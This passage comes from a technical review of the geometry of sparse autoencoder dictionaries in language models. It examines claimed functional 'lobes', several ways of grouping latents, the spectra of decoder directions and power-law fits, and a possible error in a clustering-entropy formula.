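where H is the average entropy of the two divisions, the most information they could share. An AMI of 1 means that the divisions are identical, and unrelated divisions average 0.

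The AMI was 954 standard deviations above the values Li and colleagues got by shuffling the spatial cluster labels. They do not report the AMI, but the axis of their significance plot implies that it was roughly 0.06 to 0.08. If each division split the latents into two equal halves, this AMI would mean that the two divisions agreed on about 64% to 67% of the latents, compared with 50% for unrelated divisions. Even the best combination of affinity measure and number of clusters seems to give an AMI of only around 0.2.

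An effect this small can be 954 standard deviations from chance because the dictionary is large. With 16,384 latents in equal halves, the AMI of unrelated labels has a standard deviation of about 0.00006, so an AMI of 0.06 is about 960 standard deviations from zero. In a dictionary of 1,024 latents, the same AMI would be about 60 standard deviations from zero. The figure of 954 shows that some association exists, but does not measure its strength.

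The other measure of the match was a logistic regression that predicted a latent's lobe from its decoder direction. The regression converts a weighted sum of the direction's 2,304 coordinates into a probability for each lobe. Li and colleagues fitted it on 80% of the latents and tested it on the other 20%, whereas the crystal result had no such held-out test. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for each lobe so that a large lobe cannot dominate the score.

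The accuracy was 74 standard deviations above that for random directions. Judging from the plot, balanced accuracy was roughly 0.8 to 0.88, compared with about 0.5 for random directions. This relationship looks much stronger than the one measured by the AMI. If the spatial clusters agreed with two equal lobes on 85% of the latents, the AMI would be 0.39, several times the observed value.

The results differ because the classifier was trained on the lobe labels and could use any flat boundary that separates the lobes, while clustering by cosine similarity finds the most prominent divisions in the geometry without using the labels. These divisions mostly don't match the boundaries between lobes. A latent's direction can therefore be used to predict its lobe, but the lobes are not the main clusters in the dictionary.

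Comparing pairs of latents provides a further check that does not depend on clustering. Li and colleagues calculated each latent's phi with its nearest neighbours by cosine and with a randomly chosen latent. Nearer neighbours had higher phi, and the relationship was clearer at layer 12 than at layer 0. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports a similar relationship across two GPT-2 dictionaries, with 768 and 1,536 latents. Among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the cosine explained 87% of the variance in how similarly the latents activated. Latents that close are nearly versions of the same latent, so this result supports the link between firing and direction over short distances but provides little evidence about lobes.

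### What the null models leave open

The tests use two null models. One shuffles the spatial labels, which keeps the cluster sizes but assigns latents to clusters at random. The other replaces the decoder directions with random ones, which keeps the lobes but gives every latent an arbitrary position. Both remove any connection between when a latent fires and where it points, so beating them shows that a connection exists, but not what kind. Li and colleagues say in their conclusion that they have not explained why the structure forms.

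One possibility is a single broad axis for the type of text. Suppose the model's activations on code differ from its activations on prose, on average, by a shift along one direction. Suppose also that latents in the code lobe have an average cosine of 0.05 with this direction, other latents average 0, and both groups have the scatter of 0.02 that random directions have in 2,304 dimensions. A cut-off at 0.025 would then put about 88% of the latents in the correct lobe, as good as the reported accuracy. The average cosine between two code latents would be only 0.05² = 0.0025, about an eighth of the random scatter. A classifier could therefore identify the lobes even if the latents within a lobe were hardly closer to each other than to the rest.

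A text-type axis of this kind could be a real property of the model. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found that clusters by meaning arise even without an SAE, in small networks that compress lists of the words in internet texts. But one weak axis is a much simpler structure than a set of functional regions, and the published tests cannot distinguish between the two.

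SAE training could also produce the match, or strengthen it. To reconstruct activations on code, an SAE has to reproduce whatever they have in common. It could use one latent that means "this is code", but that latent would be active on every token of code, which reduces sparsity. It could instead add a little of the common direction to each of its more specific code latents. Their decoder directions would then be partly aligned even if the model's own features for brackets and loop variables were orthogonal.

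The sparsity requirement also constrains encoders. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that activations cluster around a dominant mean direction in every layer and model it examines, and that encoder vectors must be roughly perpendicular to this direction for latents to fire sparsely. Uniformly random directions are therefore an unrealistic baseline for anything fitted to activations.

Feature splitting is another complication, because a family of split latents, like the eleven for San Francisco, probably fires in many of the same documents. If the Gemma-2-2b dictionary contains such a family, what may be one feature contributes many agreements to the AMI. A random division into training and test latents would also put members of the family in both sets, so the classifier could succeed on the test latents partly because it was trained on others from the same family.

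Firing frequency may also play a part. Phi tends to group latents of similar frequency, and frequency is related to direction. In another layer-12 dictionary for the same model, with an average L0 of 176, Li and colleagues sorted the latents by frequency and found that the last third leaned more towards the directions in which activations vary most. Lobes that differed in frequency would therefore differ somewhat in position, regardless of what their latents represented.

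Drawing random directions with the same uneven spread as the real dictionary would not solve these problems, because those directions would still have no connection to firing and would still score at chance. A stricter null has to preserve the simple connection between direction and firing and remove only the more interesting one.

Researchers could test for a text-type axis by measuring the average difference in activations between document types, removing the component along that difference from every decoder direction, and repeating both tests. They could also swap directions only between latents that fire equally often in each type of document. If the real dictionary still matched a finer set of lobes better than the swapped one did, co-occurrence would be related to geometry in a way that neither frequency nor text type explains. To control for feature splitting, they could keep each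 family of neighbouring latents entirely in either the training set or the test set.

Controlling for the effects of SAE training requires a comparison with another trained SAE. This SAE could be trained on random activations with the same mean and covariance as the real ones for each document type. If its dictionary had equally strong lobes, that would show that the result requires no finer organisation in the model. A related control is to train SAEs on the activations of untrained models. Li and colleagues ran none of these controls on the lobes, and no later study has published them.

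### Evidence from other dictionaries

Tests of lobes are rare partly because they need records of when latents fire as well as decoder directions. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes measurements on 40 published dictionaries that take seconds each because they use only the decoder. Such measurements cannot show whether latents that fire together lie together.

The closest independent check comes from biology. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained SAEs on all 18 layers of Geneformer, a transformer whose tokens are the genes active in a cell. Each dictionary had 4,608 latents in 1,152 dimensions. Kendiukhov linked latents that fired at the same token position more often than chance predicts, then used a community-detection algorithm to divide them into 6 to 12 modules per layer. The modules made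 biological sense; those at the first layer, for example, included groups for the cell cycle, immune signalling and metabolism.

The modules barely showed up in the geometry. Pairs of latents from the same module had cosines only 0.075 standard deviations higher on average than pairs from different modules. If we draw one pair of each kind at random, the pair from the same module has the higher cosine only about 52% of the time. UMAP plots of the decoder directions were shapeless clouds.

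This result weakens the general claim that latents that fire together lie together, but it does not contradict the Gemma-2-2b measurements. Kendiukhov compared average cosines and did not train a classifier to predict the modules. In the text-type axis example, a classifier could reach 88% even though pairs within the code lobe would differ from other pairs by only about 0.12 standard deviations. Kendiukhov also measured co-occurrence at one gene, which is a much narrower relation than co-occurrence within 256 tokens of text. Kendiukhov cautions that when a few groups cover nearly all latents, membership in the same group is weak evidence of a shared function. This applies even more to two or three lobes.

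At a much smaller scale, latents that fire together need not have similar directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) took the three most important latents for each of three concepts (colours, days of the week and temperature) in Llama-3.1-8B. The probability that one latent fires when another does separated the three groups clearly, but decoder cosine did not. They explain that latents which jointly represent a curved structure, such as the circle of days, can have directions nearly at right angles. Li and colleagues claim in their abstract that co-occurring groups cluster in space "at coarse enough scale", and this result is a reason to take that qualification seriously, although the test involved only nine latents.

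Bhalla and colleagues also point out that raw co-occurrence does not distinguish latents that represent parts of one structure from latents whose topics tend to appear in the same texts. Phi corrects for how often latents fire but not for shared topics, which are especially prominent in 256-token blocks. The lobes are best understood as groups of latents that fire in similar documents but do not necessarily work together in any computation.

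### How far the brain comparison holds

Li and colleagues describe their analogies as playful and "not meant to be precise". They mention Broca's area, which helps produce speech; the auditory cortex, which processes sound; and the amygdala, which they associate with emotion. The feature groups resemble brain regions in that groups identified by activity alone also differ in position.

A neuron's location in the brain, however, is separate from the signal it sends. A latent's position is the decoder direction it adds to the reconstruction, so moving the latent would change what it does. Nearby neurons can also connect through shorter fibres, but no wiring connects neighbouring latents. Finally, a brain region is a continuous piece of tissue, whereas the low AMI suggests that the lobes overlap heavily and are far from compact.

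The analogy is more useful as a point about scale. Neuroscientists study single neurons, groups of neurons and whole brain regions. Li and colleagues suggest that groups of latents may also be worth studying as units, but they do not say which scale is best.

*Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) reports how well latents for various kinds of meaning predict recorded activity in five language regions of the brain. Seven of the 25 combinations of meaning and region remained significant after correction for multiple tests, with correlations of about 0.12 to 0.14. Latents for concrete meanings, for instance, best predicted activity in the posterior temporal cortex. These correlations depend on when latents fire, not on where their decoder directions point, so they are not evidence that a dictionary is laid out like a brain.

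## Other ways of grouping a whole dictionary

The lobes that Li and colleagues found depend on their choice to link latents that fire in the same 256-token block. Researchers have also linked latents that fire on the same token, latents whose decoder directions lie in a common subspace, and latents that change the model's output in similar ways. These choices produce different groups, and the few studies that compare the groups directly have found little overlap.

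### Communities in a co-occurrence network

*Anatomy of Post-Training* aims to predict what a language model will learn from preference data, in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse response. Feature splitting can spread one behaviour over many narrow latents, so the researchers worked with clusters of latents. They used a dictionary for layer 24 of a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and recorded the text samples in which each latent fired at least once.

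They scored each pair of latents by mutual information, the measure Li and colleagues used to compare lobes with spatial clusters. Here it measures how much knowing whether one latent fired in a sample helps in guessing whether the other did. They divided this by the latents' entropies to get a score between 0, for unrelated latents, and 1.

Unlike phi, this score has no sign, so two latents that each fire in half the samples, but never in the same one, score 1, as they would if they always fired together. The problem is small for rare latents. Two latents that fire in 4% and 5% of samples score about 0.01 if they never fire together, and about 0.20 if the second fires in half of the samples where the first does.

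The researchers kept the top 1% of pairs as links and divided the resulting network with the Leiden algorithm. Leiden searches for communities, which are groups with more internal links than one would expect from how many links their members have. In a common version, each pair of latents in the same community adds

Aᵢⱼ − γkᵢkⱼ / 2M

to a score. Aᵢⱼ is 1 if latents i and j have a link and 0 otherwise, kᵢ is the number of links of latent i, M is the number of links in the network, and γ is a setting called the resolution. The algorithm starts with every latent in its own community and moves latents between communities as long as this raises the score. It then splits poorly connected communities, merges each remaining one into a single point, and repeats the process on the smaller network. After dropping communities of fewer than four latents, the researchers had 814 clusters.

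Leiden does not need the number of groups in advance, but the number it finds depends on the resolution and on which links are kept, so it is not a count of the dictionary's natural parts. Keeping the top 1% of links gives the same number of links even in a dictionary whose latents fire independently. Kendiukhov, who also used Leiden to find the gene model's modules, instead kept only links stronger than almost all of those in shuffled data (p < 0.001).

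From the preference data alone, the researchers predicted which of the 814 clusters would become more or less active in the model's responses after training, and the predictions explained about 90% of the variance in the actual changes. This is good evidence that such clusters are sensible units for describing text, but the predictions could succeed even if the latents in a cluster neither work together inside the model nor have similar directions.

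### Firing on the same token

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom (2024), in *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, counted two latents as co-occurring only if both fired on the same token. They scored pairs with the Jaccard measure and deleted weak links until no connected group had more than 200 latents. This left many latents isolated and the others in small clusters.

One cluster at layer 0 of GPT-2 small has eight latents for the days of the week. Seven each fire on one day. The eighth fires alongside any of the other seven when the day's token has no space in front of it, though it looks like a second Tuesday latent when examined alone. The cluster's only links are between this eighth latent and each of the other seven.

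Counting co-firing over whole documents would hide this arrangement, because a long timetable could activate all eight latents. On a single token, the hub can fire with either the Monday or the Tuesday latent, but those two do not fire together. Token-level co-firing can therefore show which latents jointly describe one thing.

Some of the structure is in how strongly the latents fire. Clarke and colleagues examined activation strengths within a cluster at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b for phrases such as "some of" and "all of", whose hub fires on "of" in every case. They found that the phrase tends to mean a smaller quantity, such as "many of", when the "some of" latent is stronger than the "all of" latent, and something more like "almost all of" when it is weaker. A network that records only whether latents fire together cannot represent this difference.

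Latents can also fire together because a word is ambiguous. GPT-2 small has separate latents for "how" in questions and "how" expressing degree, and both fire on phrases that could be read either way. The network alone does not show whether two latents fire together for this reason or because they combine into one meaning.

These clusters also depend on the SAE's width. Clarke and colleagues compared dictionaries of 768 to 49,152 latents trained on GPT-2 small and found smaller clusters in the wider ones. They suggest that a narrow dictionary might represent a red circle with one latent for red and one for circle, whereas a wide dictionary has room for a "red circle" latent that fires alone. So a token-level cluster could disappear in a wider dictionary even though the model is the same.

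*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) gives another reason not to treat latents that fire together as a simple list of concepts. The set of active latents behaved like such a list in a toy model with synthetic inputs, but in natural text, controlled changes of meaning did not produce matching changes in the set.

### Grouping by direction

Decoder directions can be grouped without running the model on any text. Clustering them by cosine similarity separates latents that share a subspace but point in different directions within it. K-subspace clustering is designed to group such latents together, and *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) applied it to the 16,384 decoder directions of a dictionary for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

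The method resembles K-means, except that each cluster has a low-dimensional subspace in place of a central point. If P is the projection onto a cluster's subspace, the distance of a direction d from that cluster is

‖d − Pd‖²

The algorithm assigns each direction to the nearest subspace, refits each subspace to its members, and repeats. A cluster can therefore contain directions with low cosine similarity. For example, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 0) have pairwise cosines of 0 or −1, but they all lie in one plane and so fit one cluster perfectly.

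*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines latents that fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. It reports that they tend to form pairs with opposite directions, and that each pair reconstructs a single direction in the activations. Clustering by cosine puts the two members of a pair as far apart as possible, while k-subspace clustering can put them together. Co-occurrence over long samples doesn't help identify these pairs, because latents this common fire in almost every sample.

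The result of k-subspace clustering depends on the starting subspaces. Levinson chose them with column-pivoted QR. This procedure picks one direction, subtracts the part of every other direction that lies along it, then picks the direction with the most left over, and repeats. This spreads the starting points widely. Levinson ran the algorithm with 512 clusters, averaging 32 latents each, and with 768 clusters, averaging about 21.

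Levinson clusters directions because latents that write to the same subspace may jointly encode one variable. A good fit alone is weak evidence of this, because any five directions lie exactly in some five-dimensional subspace. Like K-means, the algorithm also assigns every direction to a cluster. Levinson therefore treats the clusters as candidates for further tests.

### Grouping by effect on the output

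Latents could also be grouped by how they influence the model. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, measured a latent's influence by steering, which means adding its decoder direction to the residual stream while the model generates text. They ran the generated text back through the model and the SAE, then subtracted each latent's average activation in ordinary text from its average in steered text. The list of differences is the effect of the latent used for steering.

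A latent's effect can be quite different from what makes it fire. One Gemma-2-2b latent fires on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", but steering with it makes the model write the digits of years.

In an earlier experiment on the first version of Gemma 2B, Chalnev and colleagues built a group of latents around a wedding latent. They repeatedly looked up latents with similar effects and kept those that seemed to fit, then did the same with latents that had similar decoder directions. Of the 18 latents they found, both searches found the five for wedding, marriage, wife, husband and relationship. Only the search by effect found 11 others, including latents for bride and groom, ceremony, venue and photography, and only the search by direction found the two for parents and siblings.

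The researchers assembled this one example by hand. Their measure of effects also favours shared topics. Once steering makes the model write about a wedding, the text is likely to mention venues and photographers for the same reason that ordinary texts about weddings do. Similar effects on generated text are therefore partly another form of document-level co-occurrence.

Unless researchers correct for very common latents, steering with two unrelated latents can also appear to have similar effects. Steering with the month latent affected one latent more than three times as much as any other. That latent has no clear meaning and fires on 45% of tokens. It was also the latent most affected by steering with an unrelated latent that fires on the word "say".

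Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, avoided generated text by measuring changes in the logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next token. They removed one latent from the SAE's reconstruction, ran the rest of the model, and compared the logits with those from the full reconstruction. Repeating this in up to 64 contexts where the latent was active gave a cloud of changes. If v₁ to vₙ are these changes, rescaled to length one, their average cosine is

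C = Σ vᵢ · vₖ / n(n − 1)

where the sum runs over all i and k that differ. A value near 1 means that removing the latent always shifts the logits in the same direction.

They tested three types of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, each with about 65,000 latents. The table covers latents that were selected for their role in representing which country a city is in and that have at least eight usable contexts.

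| SAE type | Latents tested | One consistent direction | A few dimensions | Diffuse or no clear shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 (14%) | 6,620 (86%) |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 (36%) | 718 (62%) |
| Matryoshka Batch TopK | 1,750 | 6 | 530 (30%) | 1,211 (69%) |

The effects of the other 26 latents either pointed both ways along one axis or clustered around several directions. Even latents tied to a stable fact very rarely had a single consistent effect.

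Latents that support operations on the prompt, such as copying an earlier word, also rarely had an effect with one direction or a few dimensions. Hoang and colleagues selected 239 of these latents across four tasks and the three SAEs, counting a latent once for each task it served, and only six had such an effect. Removing several latents together could still reduce the model's accuracy. In one task, the model had to find trigger words in the prompt and give the label the prompt assigned to them. Removing nine latents cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others that fired about as often and as strongly left it at 93.6% on average.

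Hoang and colleagues' explanation is that copying "apple" and copying "car" require changes to different logits. Latents can therefore take part in the same operation without pushing the output in the same direction, and a grouping by average effect would miss what they have in common. The average of n vectors of length one has a squared length of

1/n + (1 − 1/n)C

With 64 contexts and C near zero, the average has a length of only about 1/8, so most of each individual effect cancels out.

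### How far the groups agree

Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, compared grouping by context with grouping by direction for 2,048 latents of GPT-2 small. For each latent, they built a network of the tokens that appear near its strong activations, linking those that appear together. They sorted the latents into 10 groups by the similarity of these networks, and separately into 10 groups by decoder cosine. The adjusted Rand index between the two groupings was 0.002. This index measures how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of latents belongs together, adjusted for chance so that identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones average 0.

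The result is weaker evidence about lobes than the number makes it look. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues compared the patterns of links and ignored which tokens the links connected, so latents about different subjects could end up in the same cluster. Even a grouping based on which tokens appear near each latent had an index of only 0.208 when compared with the network clusters. The text was also artificial, consisting of about 79,000 tokens generated from templates.

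A group based on ordinary co-firing can omit an obvious member of a category for reasons that have to do with the SAE. At layer 0 of Gemma-2-2b, Clarke and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise the number words from "one" to "ten", which gave them a direction for number words in general. The latent closest to this direction fires most strongly on "one", but it hardly ever fires on the same token as the other number latents and is missing from their cluster. The cluster for months in GPT-2 small also lacks May, although the dictionary has a latent for it. Clarke and colleagues suspect that the number-word case involves absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a more general latent's role.

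None of these studies compared all three kinds of grouping on one dictionary, so differences in model, layer and width may account for some of the disagreement. Layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b would be a good place for such a comparison, since Li et al., Clarke et al. and Chalnev et al. all studied dictionaries of about 16,000 latents there.

Until someone makes that comparison, calling a region of a dictionary "functional" is ambiguous. Li and colleagues found that latents in a lobe fire in similar documents and tend, loosely, to lie together, which does not establish that they share an effect. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports that individual latents correlated with at most one concept but generally affected many when used for steering. If a latent's firing is a poor guide to its effect, we can't infer what a lobe does from the type of document in which its latents fire most.

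Removing a whole group, as Hoang and colleagues did, is a more direct test. Researchers could remove all the latents in the code lobe and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting code. They would have to compare this with removing latents outside the lobe that fire as often and as strongly on code, because removing any latents active on code is likely to harm those predictions. To show that location also matters, they would have to compare latents inside the lobe's main region with members of the lobe that lie elsewhere.

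## The overall shape of a dictionary: spectrum and clumping

Unlike the groupings, the overall shape of a dictionary does not depend on which latents researchers choose to link. Li and colleagues measured how far the cloud of directions stretches along different dimensions, and how much the directions clump together after accounting for that stretching. The stretching is modest but clearly greater than in a random cloud, and a second team has also found it. The evidence on clumping is harder to interpret.

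### The spectrum and its random baseline

The covariance matrix of the m decoder directions describes their spread:

C = (1/m) Σ (dᵢ − d̄)(dᵢ − d̄)ᵀ

Here d̄ is the average direction. For any vector v of length one, vᵀCv is the variance of the cloud along v. The eigenvectors of C are the cloud's main axes, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its axis. The spectrum is the list of eigenvalues in descending order. Because every direction has length one, the eigenvalues sum to at most one, so a cloud that is wider along some axes must be narrower along others. Multiplying the eigenvalues by the number of dimensions n conveniently makes their average about 1.

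Random directions do not give a flat spectrum. In a finite sample, some axes get more than their share of the variance by chance. The Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about large random matrices, puts the scaled eigenvalues between

(1 − √(n/m))² and (1 + √(n/m))²

*On eigenvalues of a high-dimensional spatial-sign covariance matrix* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proves that laws of this type also hold for vectors rescaled to length one. For 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions, √(n/m) is 0.375, so the eigenvalues run from about 0.39 to 1.89. The widest axis of a purely random dictionary therefore has almost five times the variance of the narrowest. With 65,536 directions, the range shrinks to between 0.66 and 1.41.

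The participation ratio summarises a spectrum as an effective number of dimensions:

PR = (Σ λₖ)² / Σ λₖ²

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is k. For the random dictionary of 16,384 directions, it is about 2,020 out of a possible 2,304.

### How steep the measured spectra are

If eigenvalues follow a power law, λₖ is proportional to k^(−α), and a plot of log λₖ against log k is a straight line with slope −α. Li and colleagues fitted such lines to the 100 largest eigenvalues of Gemma-2-2b dictionaries. The slope was −0.47 at layer 12, but only −0.24 at layer 0 and −0.25 at layer 24. The table shows what these slopes imply if the eigenvalues lie exactly on the fitted lines, alongside the values that the Marchenko–Pastur law implies for random directions.

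| Dictionary | Slope | First eigenvalue ÷ hundredth | Participation ratio of the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | −0.24 | 3.0 | 93 |
| Layer 12 | −0.47 | 8.7 | 70 |
| Layer 24 | −0.25 | 3.2 | 93 |
| 16,384 random directions | −0.03 | 1.1 | almost 100 |

All three dictionaries are more stretched than random directions, but only mildly. At layers 0 and 24, the variance along the top 100 axes is spread about as evenly as if 93 axes shared it equally. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) fits the same kind of curve to activations inside feed-forward layers and puts the border between spread-out and concentrated spectra at an exponent of about 1.2. The dictionaries are far on the spread-out side of that border.

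If the layer-12 line continued through all 2,304 eigenvalues, the top 100 axes would hold about 18% of the variance, compared with 8% in the random dictionary, and the participation ratio (PR) of the whole spectrum would be about 1,220. If the average direction is near zero, 1/PR equals the average squared cosine over all pairs, including each direction paired with itself. A ratio of 1,220 therefore corresponds to a typical cosine of 0.028 between different latents, compared with 0.021 for random directions. Stretching on this scale cannot produce close neighbourhoods like the one around the Golden Gate Bridge latent. Those require local clumping, which barely affects the spectrum.

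Li and colleagues suggest the steeper slope at layer 12 may mean that middle layers act as a bottleneck, compressing information into fewer dimensions. A participation ratio of 70 instead of 93 would be a weak bottleneck. The slopes also count every direction in the dictionary once, whereas the information passing through a layer depends on which latents fire and how strongly.

### Whether two decades establish a power law

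From rank 1 to rank 100, the eigenvalues fall by a factor of only 8.7 at layer 12 and about 3 at the outer layers. Many smooth curves look nearly straight on logarithmic axes when the eigenvalues vary this little. The points are also unevenly spread along the logarithmic rank axis, with 90 of the 100 between ranks 11 and 100. Only ten points cover ranks 1 to 10, which show most clearly whether the largest eigenvalues follow the same line.

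A good straight-line fit on log-log axes is therefore weak evidence of a power law. If eigenvalues fell exponentially with rank, a log-log fit over the first 100 would still have an R² of about 0.80, although an exponential, unlike a power law, has a characteristic scale. The fit to the top 100 eigenvalues of the random dictionary has an even higher R², about 0.88, even though they are almost flat, with a slope of −0.03.

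Even when the underlying law is known, a short range can give the wrong exponent. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, study data whose covariance follows a power law and which then passes through one random layer of a neural network. They prove that, for polynomial activation functions of degree p, the eigenvalues follow

λⱼ ∼ (log^(p−1)(j + 1) / j)^α

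for almost all ranks. The exponent α survives, but a slowly changing logarithm multiplies the power law. With α = 1.31, fits over ranks 11 to 200 gave slopes between −1.06 and −1.17, which are 0.14 to 0.25 too shallow. Their theorem requires an exponent above 1, so it does not apply directly to these dictionaries. It does show that a difference of 0.2 between two fitted slopes need not reflect a difference in the underlying exponent. The contrast between layer 12 and the outer layers is 0.22 to 0.23.

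Approximate power laws are also common. Paquette and colleagues fed small images through several kinds of network, with both random and trained weights, and found that every layer's activations had a nearly power-law spectrum. An approximate power law in a dictionary therefore needs no special explanation in terms of concepts. The dictionary measurements show that the largest eigenvalues fall off smoothly, with no sharp break between a few important axes and the rest, but they don't establish a scale-free law. The participation ratio and the variance in the top axes both describe the cloud without assuming one.

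### The replication and two other power laws

Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated the measurement on TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the most active latents on each token. They trained three SAEs on the second layer of Gemma-2-2b, with about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents, of which 64, 128 and 256 respectively fired per token. The fitted exponents ranged from −0.54 to −0.72, with R² between 0.916 and 0.922.

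This supports the general finding that dictionary spectra fall off faster than random ones, but it does not reproduce the pattern across layers. Li and colleagues found shallow slopes in early layers, while these second-layer slopes are steeper than the steepest they found. Peter and Søgaard used a different type of SAE and trained it on only 50 million tokens. They also do not mention limiting the fit to the top 100 eigenvalues, which greatly affects the slope. For the random dictionary of 16,384 directions, the slope is −0.03 over the top 100 eigenvalues but about −0.33 over all 2,304, because the full fit includes the small eigenvalues at the bottom of the Marchenko–Pastur range.

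The same effect could explain why Peter and Søgaard found slightly shallower slopes in larger dictionaries. With 65,536 random directions, the full-range slope is about −0.17, so it changes by 0.16 between the narrowest and widest dictionaries. The measured exponents differ by at most 0.18. If the fits covered the whole spectrum, sampling noise could explain most of the trend with width, but not the slopes themselves.

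Peter and Søgaard combine the spectrum with two other measurements in what they call the dictionary power law hypothesis. Ranking latents by how often they fire gave exponents between −1.00 and −1.20, and ranking them by average squared activation gave exponents between −1.03 and −1.27. Both curves drop more steeply than a power law among the rarest and weakest latents. They interpret all three measurements as signs of one hierarchy, in which a few features capture most of the variance.

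The spectrum is separate from the other two because it does not depend on how often or how strongly latents fire. Latents with random directions would have a Marchenko–Pastur spectrum even if their firing rates followed a perfect power law, and latents that all fire equally often could still form a stretched cloud. Each axis of the cloud is also a combination of many latents, so a large eigenvalue does not identify an important latent.

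The spectrum also does not concentrate most of the variance in a few axes. If the fitted exponents held for all 2,304 eigenvalues, the top 100 would contain between 22% and 35% of the variance. The paper's practical method relies on the activation measurements instead, so its result would hold whatever the shape of the cloud. Peter and Søgaard sort the latents of a trained SAE by average squared activation and keep only the first part of the list, which reconstructs activations better than an unsorted selection of the same size.

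### Clumping beyond the overall shape

Two clouds can have the same spectrum even if one is smooth and the other consists of tight clumps. To measure clumping, Li and colleagues first reduced the cloud to its 100 widest axes, because limited data distorts the narrowest ones. They then treated the directions as samples from a distribution and estimated its entropy, which is high when points spread over a large volume and low when they crowd into small parts of it.

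Their estimate uses nearest neighbours. If the distance from point i to its nearest neighbour is rᵢ, a ball of that radius contains about one of the m points. The density near point i is therefore roughly

1 / (m V rᵢᴰ)

where D is the number of dimensions, here 100, and V is the volume of a ball of radius one. Entropy is the average of minus the logarithm of the density, so apart from constants the estimate is

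H = (D/m) Σ log rᵢ

Points in clumps have close neighbours, which lowers H. The general method can use the k-th nearest neighbour instead of the first, with a different constant.

A Gaussian, the multidimensional bell curve, has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same covariance. Li and colleagues define clustering entropy as the entropy of this Gaussian minus H, the entropy of the actual point cloud. A Gaussian cloud should score zero, however stretched it is, and a clumpy cloud should score higher.

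The Gaussian formula printed in their paper appears to contain an error. The entropy of a Gaussian with eigenvalues λᵢ is

(D/2)(1 + log 2π) + ½ Σ log λᵢ

but the paper omits the factor of one half before the sum. Changing the scale of the cloud reveals the problem. Doubling every coordinate multiplies each eigenvalue by four and doubles each neighbour distance. The correct Gaussian entropy and H both rise by D log 2, so clustering entropy stays the same, as a measure of clumping should. The printed formula rises by twice as much, which would add about 69 to the clustering entropy of a 100-dimensional cloud without moving any point relative to the others. (These entropies are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.)

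The mistake may be only in the printed formula, but it would matter if it was also in the calculation, because unit-length directions in 2,304 dimensions have very small eigenvalues, with large negative logarithms. If the fitted slopes held through the whole spectrum, the missing half would lower clustering entropy by about 320 nats at layer 12 and about 350 at layers 0 and 24. The results would probably be negative, which the definition does not allow, and layer 12 would gain about 30 nats over the outer layers from the error alone.

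The paper also describes its results inconsistently. It says that the cloud is strongly clustered, particularly in the middle layers, but it reports "reduced clustering entropy" there, and by its definition stronger clustering means higher clustering entropy. The two statements agree if the reduced quantity is the plain entropy H, which is lower when points crowd together. If it is the clustering entropy the paper defines, the middle layers are the least clumped. The claim about how clumping varies with depth is therefore unreliable until someone recalculates the clustering entropy.

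Entropy is difficult to estimate in 100 dimensions because the method assumes that density is roughly constant out to the nearest neighbour, which must therefore be close. In a round Gaussian cloud of 16,384 points, the nearest neighbour is about three quarters as far away as a typical other point. The density changes greatly over that distance, and the estimate of H comes out about 15 nats too high, so a smooth cloud would score about −15 instead of zero. A better baseline is to run the same estimator on points drawn from a Gaussian with the measured covariance, so that both estimates share much of the same bias.

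Even a reliable positive score would not show what kind of clumping a dictionary has. The formula multiplies the average logarithm of the distances by 100, so close pairs have a large effect on H. If a tenth of the latents had a neighbour at half the usual distance, H would fall by about 7 nats. Families of split latents could produce such pairs even in a dictionary with no lobes or larger regions. The neighbourhoods in maps of Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries make some clumping very likely, but clustering entropy does not yet measure how much there is.

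### Directions drawn to match the activations

Li and colleagues compared the spectrum with that of a round Gaussian cloud, which is as unrealistic a baseline here as random directions were for the lobes. An SAE has to reconstruct activations that vary more in some dimensions than in others, so its decoder directions probably vary more in those dimensions too. A fairer baseline would draw random vectors from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the activations and rescale each to length one. These vectors would have the overall shape that the activations impose, but no clumps or arrangement by meaning.

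In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used this recipe for another purpose, to set the starting directions of SAEs in experiments centred on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. They estimated the covariance from 100,000 tokens. Li and colleagues did not compare the spectrum of a trained dictionary with that of a set of directions generated this way.

Theory gives a good idea of what the comparison set would look like. If the activations have eigenvalues λᵢ, then the rescaled draws have the eigenvalues

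δᵢ = E[λᵢYᵢ² / Σ λⱼYⱼ²]

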